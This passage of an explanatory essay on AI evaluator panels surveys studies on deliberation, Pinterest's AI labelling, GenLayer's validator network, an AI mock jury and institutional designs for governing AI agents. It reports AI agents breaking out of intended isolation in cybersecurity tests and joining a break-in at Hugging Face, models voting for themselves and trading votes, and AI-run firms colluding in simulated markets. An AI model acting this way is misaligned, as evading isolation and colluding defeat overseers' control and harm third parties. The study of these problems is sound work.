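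The courtroom procedure also changed which mistakes were common. About 82% of the single model's errors were wrong "no" answers, compared with 66% of the courtroom's. Steging and colleagues think the more polarised format may be responsible. Another possible reason is that the plaintiff, who always argued for "yes", spoke first and last. If a platform had the plaintiff argue for removing a comment, the procedure might remove more comments than if the sides were swapped. Running each case both ways would reveal such a bias.

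### Writing rules together

Panels can also write the rules that evaluators later apply. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked groups of models to write laws for four invented problems, including a self-driving car's collision and a symphony composed by an AI. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, gave reasons and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and a tie earned 5.

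Some groups consisted of five copies of one model, and others of ten different models. Copies voted for themselves far more often than models in the mixed groups did. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds among its own copies, while the highest rate for any model in the mixed groups was 44%. Copies were also more likely to vote for a member that had voted for them in the previous round (45% against 16%). In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1's proposals won most often, in 17.5% of rounds, and a quarter of rounds had no winner.

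Hota and Jokinen conclude that variety makes models less self-serving. Group size explains part of the difference, since a model voting at random would pick itself 20% of the time in a group of five copies and 10% of the time in a mixed group of ten. But models like Llama 2 voted for themselves too often for group size alone to explain. Hota and Jokinen also found that votes formed a denser network among copies (0.25 against 0.11). Group size fully explains this result, because with one vote per member the density is 1/4 in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten, however the members vote.

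The points gave every model a reason to promote its own rule, so the experiment shows how models may behave when developers reward them for winning. Nobody assessed the quality of the winning rules, and Hota and Jokinen note that some proposals may have been rewordings of others.

#### Deliberated rules against rules found by search

Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, measured how well rules worked in 180 simulations of a game played by six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each group played with no rules of its own, with rules it wrote by deliberation, or with rules from an automated search. In the deliberating groups, each member could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and the group adopted those that won a majority. The search used a method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), in which a language model repeatedly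 varies a list of rules and keeps versions that score well.

In one of the three games, a public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. With six players and m = 1.5, a contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by keeping everything while the others contribute. The researchers combined productivity, survival and harm into a score for each run, with a practical maximum of about 0.6.

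| Multiplier m | No rules | Deliberated rules | Rules found by search at m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 1.5, the searched rules did best. They required players to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. At m = 0.75, the group gets back less than it puts in, so the same rules forced players to keep wasting tokens. The deliberating groups could see the multiplier and adjust, and at all three values of m they did better than groups without rules. Searched rules also did best in a game of gathering resources on a grid, but neither kind of rule helped in a trading game.

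The comparison favours the search at m = 1.5, because the search had many attempts to raise the score at that value before the test. A fairer test would rerun the search whenever the multiplier changed. But a platform's circumstances do change, and a rule that worked well against last year's insults may fail against new ones.

Niranjani and colleagues also report that none of 30 deliberating groups proposed punishment, which they attribute to a group's reluctance to punish its own members. That conclusion seems too strong, because one of their own examples of a deliberated rule is a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The claim holds only for punishment that the punisher pays for, and only ten of the 30 groups were playing the public goods game, where players can buy it. The groups may not have thought of it, or may have preferred a cheaper penalty.

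### Testing whether changed verdicts are better

The Reddit, dilemma and jury experiments show that changing the procedure can change the verdict, even with the same evaluators and the same case. They don't show that the new verdicts are better, because they included no independent judgment of the cases in which discussion changed the verdict.

Researchers can get a reference standard by choosing cases on which people agree. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes a test with 100 cases from Scruples, a collection of stories from the same Reddit forum. More than 45 people had judged each story, nearly unanimously. The researchers recorded the AI group's majority vote after discussion and the underlying model's answer without discussion, which helps to separate the model's existing leanings from the effect of the group. Such a test can show whether discussion worsens decisions in easy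 cases, but it reveals little about disputed cases, where a platform has most reason to use a panel.

For disputed cases, a platform could ask experienced moderators to decide a new set of comments under its written rule, without seeing any AI verdict. Several moderators would have to judge each comment, since the two reviewers of disputed Bluesky posts had a kappa of only 0.27. The AI panel would vote, deliberate and vote again. Where the second vote differed from the first, the platform would count how often the new verdict matched the moderators' majority. A further baseline would be a single model that reviewed its own answer, using as many calls as the panel.

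The test would need roughly 1,900 comments if discussion changed 10% of verdicts and the moderators sided with the new verdict in 60% of those cases. That many comments would yield about 190 changed verdicts, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance. None of the experiments with moral dilemmas or juries meets these requirements, although the Reddit study had enough cases and lacked only the independent human rulings.

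The moderators could also discuss the comments in groups after giving their separate rulings. If they and the AI panel moved in the same direction, the panel's shift would at least be one that informed people also make after hearing the arguments. If the panel became more tolerant of insults but the moderators did not, the platform would have good reason to prefer the panel's first vote. Agreement between the two groups after discussion would still be weaker evidence than a match with the moderators' separate rulings, because people can also talk each other into mistakes.

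## Panels in real use and public trials

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has compared a panel of AI evaluators with expert rulings on two of its content policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the comparison. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a policy. Each day it draws a sample of posts, favouring those with many views or a high risk score, and an AI model labels them. The system then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

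The reference standard is a "gold set" of posts that specialists in the policy have labelled. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), when a policy changes, the specialists relabel the same posts under the new wording, and Pinterest rescores every human and AI labeller against the new answers.

### Three models and three people on two policies

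The main measure was F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that were correct) and R is recall (the share of violations flagged). Pinterest keeps absolute scores confidential, so the table shows how many percentage points each score differs from that of one trained, non-specialist reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts wrongly flagged, so a negative difference is an improvement.

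| | Policy A: F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Policy B: F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.7 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Three models, majority | −1.8 | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.8 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

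Dobi and colleagues don't list the panel's members, but their description fits the three models in the table. If so, the panel's F1 scores on the two policies were 2.3 and 1.5 points above its members' average, but 2.0 and 3.0 points below Gemini's. They write that the best individual models trail the human reviewer and that the panel recovers most of the gap, but in their table Gemini is slightly ahead of the reviewer on both policies.

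F1 may be the wrong measure for Pinterest's purpose, however. If θ is the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, the measured prevalence is

rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose one view in 1,000 goes to violating content. A labeller with 90% recall that wrongly flags only 0.1% of permitted content would report 1.9 in 1,000, nearly double the true rate. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, since the same labeller with no false positives would report 0.9 in 1,000. The panel's false positive rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than Gemini's on policy A and 3.1 points lower on policy B, which is a good reason for Pinterest to prefer the panel.

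GPT-5.4 alone had the same false positive rate as the panel on policy A and a lower one on policy B. The panel's recall was 3.0 points higher on policy A and 7.1 points higher on policy B, but it used three times as many model calls. Changing the prompt can reduce false positives with fewer model calls. When Tian and colleagues gave an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompt designed to do this, its false positive rate on adult content fell by 17.3 points and its recall fell by 5.3.

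The differences between the labellers are uncertain because the comparison has no margins of error. The models may also have had an advantage over the reviewers, since Tian and colleagues describe engineers repeatedly revising a prompt after testing it on the gold set, which can fit the prompt to those posts. Difficult posts are more common in the gold set than on the platform as a whole, so false positive rates are probably higher on it than in ordinary use.

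### Whether Pinterest's panel is in production

Pinterest most likely tested this panel but uses a single model for the daily measurements, which have run for over a year. Dobi and colleagues describe the production labeller as "a multimodal LLM", meaning one model that reads both images and text, and mention the panel only in an appendix that compares labellers. Some other Pinterest system may combine several models, since Tian and colleagues remark that Pinterest's "production systems employ ensemble approaches", but they don't describe these approaches.

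The only panels Pinterest has certainly used are human. It used to measure prevalence by majority vote of three reviewers, and Tian and colleagues report that switching to an AI model cut the cost more than thirtyfold. Pinterest still checks the model against three-person majorities before putting a new measurement into use.

Neither arrangement decides what happens to a post. Dobi and colleagues say the labels never trigger enforcement against content or users, so a wrong label distorts a statistic but doesn't cause a picture to be removed. They also note that Google uses language models to review advertisements and that OpenAI and Meta have built models to detect harmful content, but they don't describe any of these systems as a panel.

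### GenLayer's network of AI validators

GenLayer is a blockchain network, a shared record kept by many independent computers, designed to rule on questions that ordinary software can't settle. CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* (2025) gives the example of a prediction market, where people bet on future events. If the market pays out on a disputed reading of its terms, the losing side could ask GenLayer for a ruling. Validators make the decisions. They are operators who deposit money and connect their computers to AI models of their choice.

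GenLayer calls the procedure Optimistic Democracy. It works as follows:

1. The network selects a small group of validators at random. One of them, the leader, runs the request through an AI model and proposes a result.
2. The other validators examine the request for themselves and submit encrypted votes, so that nobody can copy anyone else's.
3. The leader reveals its data and the validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the result. Otherwise it may try a new leader or mark the case undetermined.
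4. For a limited time, anyone who puts up a bond can appeal. Validators who took no part in the first round decide whether to reopen the case.
5. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result, and old and new validators vote on it together.
6. The result becomes permanent when the time for appeals runs out or the last possible round ends.

CoinDesk reported successive rounds of 5, 11, 23, 47 and 95 validators. *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, a document from GenLayer Labs, confirms the first three numbers. It also lists groups of 7, 13 and 25 members that decide whether to reopen a case. Each full round after the first has one member fewer than the previous round and the reopening group combined (5 + 7 − 1 = 11). The same pattern gives 47 for the fourth round, so CoinDesk's longer sequence is plausible. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* (January 2026) gives the upper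 limit as 1,000.

#### The appeal to Condorcet

GenLayer's documentation cites Condorcet's jury theorem as showing that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right "than any individual". That overstates the theorem, which also requires each member to be right more than half the time and doesn't guarantee that a group will beat its best member. A pitch deck that CoinDesk quotes does include the accuracy requirement.

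Independence is harder to achieve. Encryption hides the validators' votes, but validators may still see the leader's answer. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration*, a guide for validators, describes two ways of checking a proposal. In one, the validator produces its own result and a model judges whether it is equivalent to the leader's. In the other, the validator only judges whether the leader's result meets the stated criteria. The second resembles the opinion-leader model, since a persuasive but wrong proposal could mislead every validator.

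The validators may also run the same model. The guide recommends starting with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but doesn't require validators on a panel to use different ones. When CoinDesk raised this concern, Albert Castellana, who leads the company behind the project, replied that every query uses a new random seed and so gets a different answer, and that validators can choose different models. The first point is weak, because Chen found that runs of one model share far more errors than different models do.

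#### Paying validators to agree

Validators earn fees for voting with the majority and pay a penalty for voting against it. Earlier experiments gave AI evaluators little reason to vote strategically, but here their operators have one. Suppose four validators all use a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives them the same answer. The fifth could use an unrelated model that is right 80% of the time, but on a yes-or-no question it would agree with the other four only

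0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62% of the time. If it switched to their model, it would always agree and always collect its fee. The panel would lose its only independent member, and the rewards would have encouraged exactly the shared errors that the network needs to avoid.

The Bradbury announcement also suggests that validators save money by training a small model on the answers they have collected from repeated requests. The small model could then repeat mistakes in those answers. GenLayer is considering countermeasures, including extra rewards for validators that run the least used models. It also estimates that paying validators 60 to 100 times the cost of running a model would make it unprofitable to accept every proposal without checking. That might stop validators from skipping the check, but it wouldn't stop them from working hard to predict the majority.

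#### What a larger appeal adds

An appeal is less useful the more the new validators' errors overlap with those of the original validators. In the table, each validator is assumed to be right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The last column uses the earlier example of shared errors, in which a common cause determines every vote in 40% of cases, so accuracy can't exceed 88%.

| Validators | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with shared errors |
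|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| 23 | 97.9% | 86.7% |
| 47 | 99.8% | 87.9% |
| 95 | nearly 100% | 88.0% |

When validators share errors, increasing the panel from 5 to 23 raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but increasing it from 23 to 95 adds only 1.3. Five validators rule wrongly in 21.8% of cases. More than half of those errors (12 percentage points) occur when the common cause misleads every validator, so no appeal would correct them.

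The figures are for typical cases, which people don't appeal. If each validator has only a 40% chance of judging an appealed case correctly, a panel of five gets it right 32% of the time and a panel of 23 gets it right 16% of the time. An appeal then helps only if it changes something besides the number of validators, such as the evidence or the quality of the models. Castellana argues that it does, because validators have reason to use better models when more is at stake.

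None of these documents reports measurements of how accurate GenLayer's rulings are. In January 2026 the company was still working out how to measure the effect of correlation between models, and it planned to build test cases with known outcomes on Bradbury.

#### Whether the network is live

CoinDesk reported in April 2025 that GenLayer's main network should start by the end of that year. It had not started by January 2026, when Bradbury, the second of three test networks, was still in preparation. GenLayer planned to complete the third test network and then security audits before launching the main one. Some projects already used a centralised simulation of the system in production. These projects might be getting real rulings from GenLayer's software, but without the independent operators that are supposed to make those rulings trustworthy.

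In July 2026, The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reported a wider initiative called Internet Court, a common standard for contracts, payments and disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses. The launch is evidence of commercial interest, but it doesn't show that the main network was running or that its rulings were good.

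### A private tribunal for journalism

Another attempt at AI arbitration, Objection, closed within months of its launch in the spring of 2026. The businessman Aron D'Souza, who launched it, described it as a "private AI tribunal" for disputed claims in the media. According to Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, its cases included a dispute over whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted "horse dewormer" as a Covid-19 cure and another over Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal.

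The company took the site down in late May. D'Souza told Parmar that customers wanted more complex investigations and that his team was rebuilding the site. The launch publicity called Objection "an AI judge", so it may have relied on one evaluator rather than a panel. Its cases also mixed different kinds of question, which a single rating of "true" or "false" would conceal. Whether Rogan recommended a drug is largely a matter of record, while whether someone is a war criminal depends on disputed facts and the interpretation of international law.

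### The mock trial in North Carolina

On October 24, 2025, the law school of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The school's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case. Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old Black student, stood by while another student demanded money from a white 15-year-old. The victim testified that Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare, and that he would have tried to run if Justus hadn't been there. Justus testified that he never moved towards the victim and knew nothing about the robbery.

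Law students argued the case live while the organisers fed the models a text version. The main issue was whether Justus shared the robber's intent or had only been present. At first ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok called itself "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit because the prosecution had not proved shared intent.

The discussion turned a split panel into a unanimous one, but it's impossible to tell from one trial why ChatGPT changed its position. Claude had already argued that mere presence was not enough, and ChatGPT's final explanation used similar reasoning. The change could be due to persuasion or conformity, or ChatGPT might have reached the same conclusion by reviewing the evidence again on its own.

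Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial afterwards, noticed that some of the models' confidence scores were around 0.55 when the model's stated position was undecided. If 0.55 was the probability of guilt, he argued, the model should have voted to acquit, because a 45% chance of innocence is far more than a reasonable doubt. The score may have meant something else, but then a court couldn't use it to check whether the jury had applied the right standard.

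#### Why the verdict doesn't settle who was right

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial and presided over it, based it on a juvenile case in which he had been the defence lawyer. In the real case, a judge sitting without a jury convicted the teenager, and the state's court of appeals upheld the conviction. That was the only conviction, although the law school's account contrasts the AI acquittal with "consistent human convictions". Kennedy, an experienced lawyer, estimated that human courts would convict "a number of times" on such facts.

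The judge and the models also saw different evidence, since the judge watched the real witnesses and the models read the words of students playing fictional ones. Even a small change in how the victim described the scene could matter in a case about intent. The appeal doesn't show which verdict was right either, because appeals courts usually ask whether the evidence was sufficient for a conviction, and it can be sufficient even if another reasonable judge would have acquitted.

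Nobody can check either verdict against the teenager's actual intentions. Even knowing those intentions wouldn't fully settle which verdict was correct, because a court has to decide whether the prosecution proved its case. It should acquit even a guilty person if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt.

Even if the correct verdict were known, a single disagreement would be weak evidence of which decision-maker is more accurate. Suppose one is right in 90% of cases and another in 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 42% of cases, and the less accurate one is right in one-seventh of those. Similarly, the acquittal of Justus is weak evidence that the jury was accurate, because a jury that acquitted every defendant would have reached the same verdict.

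Kennedy wanted to explore accuracy, bias, efficiency and legitimacy, but the trial is better for raising those questions than for answering them. A researcher could test for bias without knowing the right verdict by giving the models the same transcript many times and changing only the students' races. If the conviction rate changed with race, the models would be treating like cases differently. Running the transcript without letting the models discuss it would also show how often deliberation changes the outcome.

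### Measuring accuracy in a live system

Operators of a working panel can record what laboratory experiments can't, such as what decisions cost, how long they take and how people behave when money is at stake. GenLayer, for example, could find out whether validators converge on one model to collect their fees. An operator that records every member's vote can also compare the panel's accuracy with each member's once it has trusted answers for some of the cases.

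Without those answers, a good panel and a bad one can produce the same pattern of votes. Suppose a common cause fixes all the votes of the five validators above in 40% of cases. The panel's accuracy would be 90% if that cause were always right and 50% if it were always wrong, but the pattern of unanimous and split votes would be identical either way.

Tian and colleagues measure agreement and correctness separately. When Pinterest's labellers agree with one another but not with the specialists, the company suspects that the labellers share a misunderstanding of the policy.

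Appeals are also an unreliable measure of error. A low appeal rate might mean people accept the rulings, or that the bond is too expensive. Appealed cases are not a representative sample of all cases, and an appeal panel that shares the first panel's mistakes will uphold them. A high rate of successful appeals could mean the first round is careless, or that the second is good at correcting it.

Pinterest's remedy is to send people a random sample of the posts its model labels each day. An arbitration network could similarly ask experienced arbitrators to rule on a random selection of finished cases, including unanimous ones that nobody appealed, without telling them how the panel ruled. If the panel's accuracy were about 85%, a sample of 400 cases would measure it to within about 3.5 percentage points, provided the arbitrators agreed on the right rulings.

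## What an institution needs besides accuracy

Such an audit can measure how often a panel is right, but the people who live under its rulings also need to predict them. If users can't tell which jokes about Dana the platform will remove, they can't easily follow the rule or object when others break it. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which a community keeps order without police, provided its members share one view of which acts deserve punishment.

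### A shared answer to what is punishable

In the model, two buyers deal repeatedly with a seller who can save money by delivering bad goods. The buyers can't sue, so they can only punish the seller by not buying for a while. Suppose each buyer pays $10 a month, an honest delivery costs the seller $6, and the seller values next month's profit at 90% of this month's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $6. If only that buyer boycotts the seller for a month, the seller loses 0.9 × $4 = $3.60, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses $7.20, which is more than it saved by cheating.

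The buyers therefore have to act together, and they may disagree about what counts as a wrong. A late delivery could ruin one of them and hardly matter to the other. Hadfield and Weingast add a third party, such as a merchants' guild or village elders, that classifies each delivery as wrongful or not. Later papers, including *Normative Modules* (2024), call this a classification institution. Each buyer joins a boycott over a wrong done to the other because staying out would suggest that it no longer supported the system, and the other would then stop boycotting too.

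Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an institution needs several qualities:

- Clarity and uniqueness: everyone can find out the same answer, which usually takes a final arbiter to settle gaps and ambiguities.
- Generality: the rules protect everyone whose help with punishment the system needs, in terms abstract enough to cover unforeseen cases.
- Stability: a boycott today is worth its cost only if the same rules will protect the buyer later.
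- Impersonality: the same facts lead to the same classification, whoever applies the rules.
- Openness: people can put their own circumstances and reasons to the institution.

They proved that clear and unique classifications can sustain order in the model, but not that order requires them. They suspected that a community could tolerate some ambiguity, though the limits might be sharp.

### Panels whose verdicts depend on their members

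A platform that draws three evaluators from a large pool for each comment may fail the test of impersonality. Suppose all the evaluators are right on the same 90% of comments, and six in ten are right on each of the remaining, disputed comments. A majority of three is right on 65% of the disputed comments and 96.5% of all comments. But if the platform drew two panels for the same disputed comment, they would disagree 46% of the time. A single fixed evaluator from the pool would typically be right on 96% of all comments, only half a percentage point lower, and users could gradually learn how it rules.

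In Hadfield and Weingast's model, this disagreement could undermine enforcement. If each buyer consulted a different panel, one might boycott while the other kept buying. The first couldn't tell whether the second had received a different ruling or had given up on the system. Accuracy over thousands of cases wouldn't help, because the buyers have to coordinate on each case.

The model doesn't require a single evaluator, however. A supreme court usually has several judges, but it issues one ruling that binds everyone. A platform could keep a fixed panel, publish one ruling per case and treat that ruling as a precedent. Before replacing or updating a member, it could rerun a set of old cases to see how many verdicts would change. But people could bribe or target a fixed panel's members before a case begins, which they can't do when the members are yet to be drawn at random, as in GenLayer.

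### Human juries and predictions of their rulings

A panel of AI evaluators may give everyone the same answer without having any right to set the standard. One proposal that builds on Hadfield and Weingast's work leaves that task to people. Its Model Specification Institutions would bring together citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to write standards and rule on example cases. Democratic procedures, rather than AI companies, would determine who takes part.

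Developers could train AI agents on the institution's rulings, and an agent unsure about a case could query the institution while working. For example, a retailers' association might set up such an institution to decide whether a member's purchasing agent may drop a supplier at a local politician's request. A human jury could answer, or a model that predicts what such a jury would decide. The institution would regularly put real cases to human juries to keep the predictions accurate.

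Predictions of a jury's ruling can be checked against the ruling itself. If a jury of users rules that the comment about Dana breaks the rule, an evaluator that predicted otherwise was wrong about the jury, whatever the philosophical status of the rule. The platform can then combine several evaluators as it would other forecasters, weighting each by its record. But a jury's ruling also depends on who is on it. If 60% of users would ban a comment, a jury of eleven drawn at random and voting by majority would ban it 75% of the time, so even the best possible predictor would be wrong about one jury in four.

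Unlike a predictor, a jury can also question Dana and the writer, notice that the rule never anticipated a case, and decide that the old standard was too harsh. A predictor trained on past rulings would keep applying the old standard until juries had replaced enough of those rulings with new ones. A jury's ruling settles what the standard is, while a prediction is only evidence of how a jury would rule, so a writer who loses on a prediction can reasonably ask for a jury.

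As with selective deliberation, juries that hear only cases where the predictor has low confidence will never correct its confident mistakes. Jurors who see the prediction first may also adopt it, and the predictor would then be learning partly from its own output. Model Specification Institutions are still a proposal, and a trial would need to measure both effects.

### How well AI agents infer a group's norms

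Where no institution announces its rulings, an agent has to infer them from how others behave. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in grid simulations of places such as a café and a post office. An AI newcomer had to run simple errands, such as ordering and leaving, among agents who followed a hidden norm. A norm might forbid one of the doors or require a zigzag queue. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that models couldn't rely on conventions learned in training.

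Any agent that broke the norm received a red X that everyone could see. After 200 steps, the newcomer took its last written guess at the norm into new episodes. The newcomer succeeded only if it finished its errands without breaking the norm. The table gives success rates for four types of norm, in layouts the newcomer had already seen.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
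| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying it. The two leading models had different strengths, but using the better one for each type of norm would have raised success to only 59%.

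People reached 88%, counting only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. If the attempts were independent, people could have reached 88% by succeeding on as few as 41% of them. The figure was mainly meant to show that the tasks are solvable, and it does, but it doesn't establish that people are better at them than the models.

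The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule go unpunished, but changed its mind only after it received a red X itself. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on new norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned little from watching others.

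Li and colleagues' simulation is simpler than a real community, where norms change and many violations go unpunished. On a discussion platform, silence after an insult may mean that people approved, were afraid to object or never read it. Real norms are also less arbitrary, so a model's general knowledge might help it infer them. Still, the results give a platform a reason to publish its rulings instead of expecting AI agents to infer them. A published rule against "humiliating" comments would, however, leave more room for doubt than a rule about doors.

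### Sealed votes, dissents and appeals

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws seven principles for groups of AI agents from research on human institutions. He applies them to science, where AI agents now write and review papers, and runs an experimental journal that uses five of them. He presents the principles as hypotheses and pairs each with a question for experiments to answer. Several apply directly to choices about a panel.

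Törnberg recommends recording each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see one another's. The Reddit experiment supports this, since speaking order strongly affected the verdicts when models could see earlier ones. Telling AI reviewers to work alone may not be enough to stop them from sharing assessments. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

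He also recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording which model produced each review. Coming from different companies is only a rough sign that models are independent, because Kohli found that errors were correlated nearly as much between companies as within them.

A platform can also record dissents. If a panel votes 2–1 to ban the comment about Dana, the ruling can bind everyone while the platform keeps a record of how the dissenter read "humiliate". If panelists repeatedly dissented over one word, the platform would know which part of the rule to rewrite. He et al. tested an automated version of this process, repeatedly rewriting ambiguous rules to make models' judgments more consistent, and reported promising initial results. A person should still check the new wording, since a rewrite can make a rule clearer by changing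 its intended meaning.

Törnberg wants decisions to come with recorded reasons that others can examine. On a moderation panel, each evaluator could record the clause, the words in the comment and the facts about intent that it relied on. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict, but a platform can test them. If an evaluator's stated reason for banning a comment is the writer's earlier posts, the platform can rerun the evaluator without those posts.

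Recorded reasons also give a writer something to appeal against. Törnberg warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless they are truly independent. Suppose a panel is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and people appeal half of the wrong rulings and a tenth of the right ones. The appeal body is also right 80% of the time. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the panel's, it corrects 40 wrong rulings and overturns 8 right ones, a net gain of 32. If the correlation is 0.1, it corrects 72 and overturns 14, a net gain of 58. But if people appealed every ruling, the net gain would be zero at either correlation, because the appeal body would decide every case with the same accuracy as the panel. Even a differently composed appeal body of equal skill is therefore useful only when people appeal wrong rulings at a higher rate than right ones.

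Törnberg argues that purposes and acceptable risks must remain under human authority that answers to the people affected. Experiments can test whether agents follow an objective but can't determine whether the objective is legitimate. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) starts with the earlier decision of whether to use AI for the task at all. It then identifies later choices that affected people could help make, including what data to collect, who labels it and what the system should optimise. Users of the platform might accept AI rulings on slurs but want people to decide questions of intent. The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiments.

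### Attaching penalties to rulings

A ruling changes behaviour only if it has consequences. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose placing AI agents under a public "governance graph", a map of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. A machine-readable document, the manifest, lists forbidden acts and their penalties. A program called the Oracle checks agents' observable actions against the manifest. Another program, the Controller, moves offenders from "active" to "warning" or "suspended", and good behaviour can restore their standing. A log that nobody can alter records every step for audits and disputes.

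The penalty S should exceed what an agent gains by breaking the rule, Δu. This is enough if the Oracle catches every violation and never penalises a compliant agent. If it catches a share d of violations and wrongly penalises a share f of compliant acts, deterrence requires

(d − f) × S > Δu

An evaluator that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case has d = 0.7 and f = 0.3, so the penalty must be more than 2.5 times the gain. The earlier panel of nine with shared errors was right 82% of the time, so a penalty of 1.6 times the gain is enough. Better evaluators therefore allow milder penalties, which reduce the harm to anyone penalised by mistake.

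The formula assumes that agents can't predict which violations will go undetected. If every member of a panel misses politely worded insults, writers can learn to phrase their insults politely, and no increase in the penalty will deter them. Consistent mistakes are easier to exploit than random ones because writers can predict them.

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the framework on collusion in simulated markets where two AI-run firms chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could raise prices by each leaving some goods to the other. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of 90 runs under a governance graph. A ban written into the firms' instructions, without penalties, made no reliable difference.

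This is good evidence that enforcement can matter more than a written prohibition, at least in this market. The test provides little evidence about panels or vague rules, because a program could measure the signs of collusion in market data. It is much harder to tell from public data whether a writer meant to humiliate Dana.

### Several evaluators or one

#### Control and visible disagreement

When a platform relies on a single evaluator, whoever controls that evaluator controls every ruling. On a panel of three models from different makers, a company that secretly biased its model could change the outcome only where the other two disagreed. If those two agree on 80% of cases, the company could sway only the remaining 20%. The platform still picks the members, writes the prompt and sets the threshold, so a panel protects users from the models' makers better than from the platform. This argument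 rests on arithmetic, and a proper test would include a deliberately corrupted member.

Another reason to use several evaluators is that they can reveal when a rule has more than one reasonable reading, though a single model could also list competing readings if asked. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that supporters of AI legal interpretation expect it to limit judges' freedom to pick whichever dictionary suits them. But a judge who can choose among models might pick whichever model suits them instead. Requiring judges to use the same panel of models every time, and to record its dissents, would make this harder.

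In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to such disagreement. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. Participants relied too much on advisers that largely agreed. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. A human moderator might therefore benefit from seeing a 2–1 vote with reasons, though these tasks had known outcomes and didn't involve interpreting a rule.

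#### The appearance of independence

Some experimental evidence also supports the objection that several evaluators look more independent than they are. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed various statements with three GPT-4o agents, and the researchers controlled which side each agent took. On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. The agents' agreement was not evidence of three independent judgments, because they all ran on the same model.

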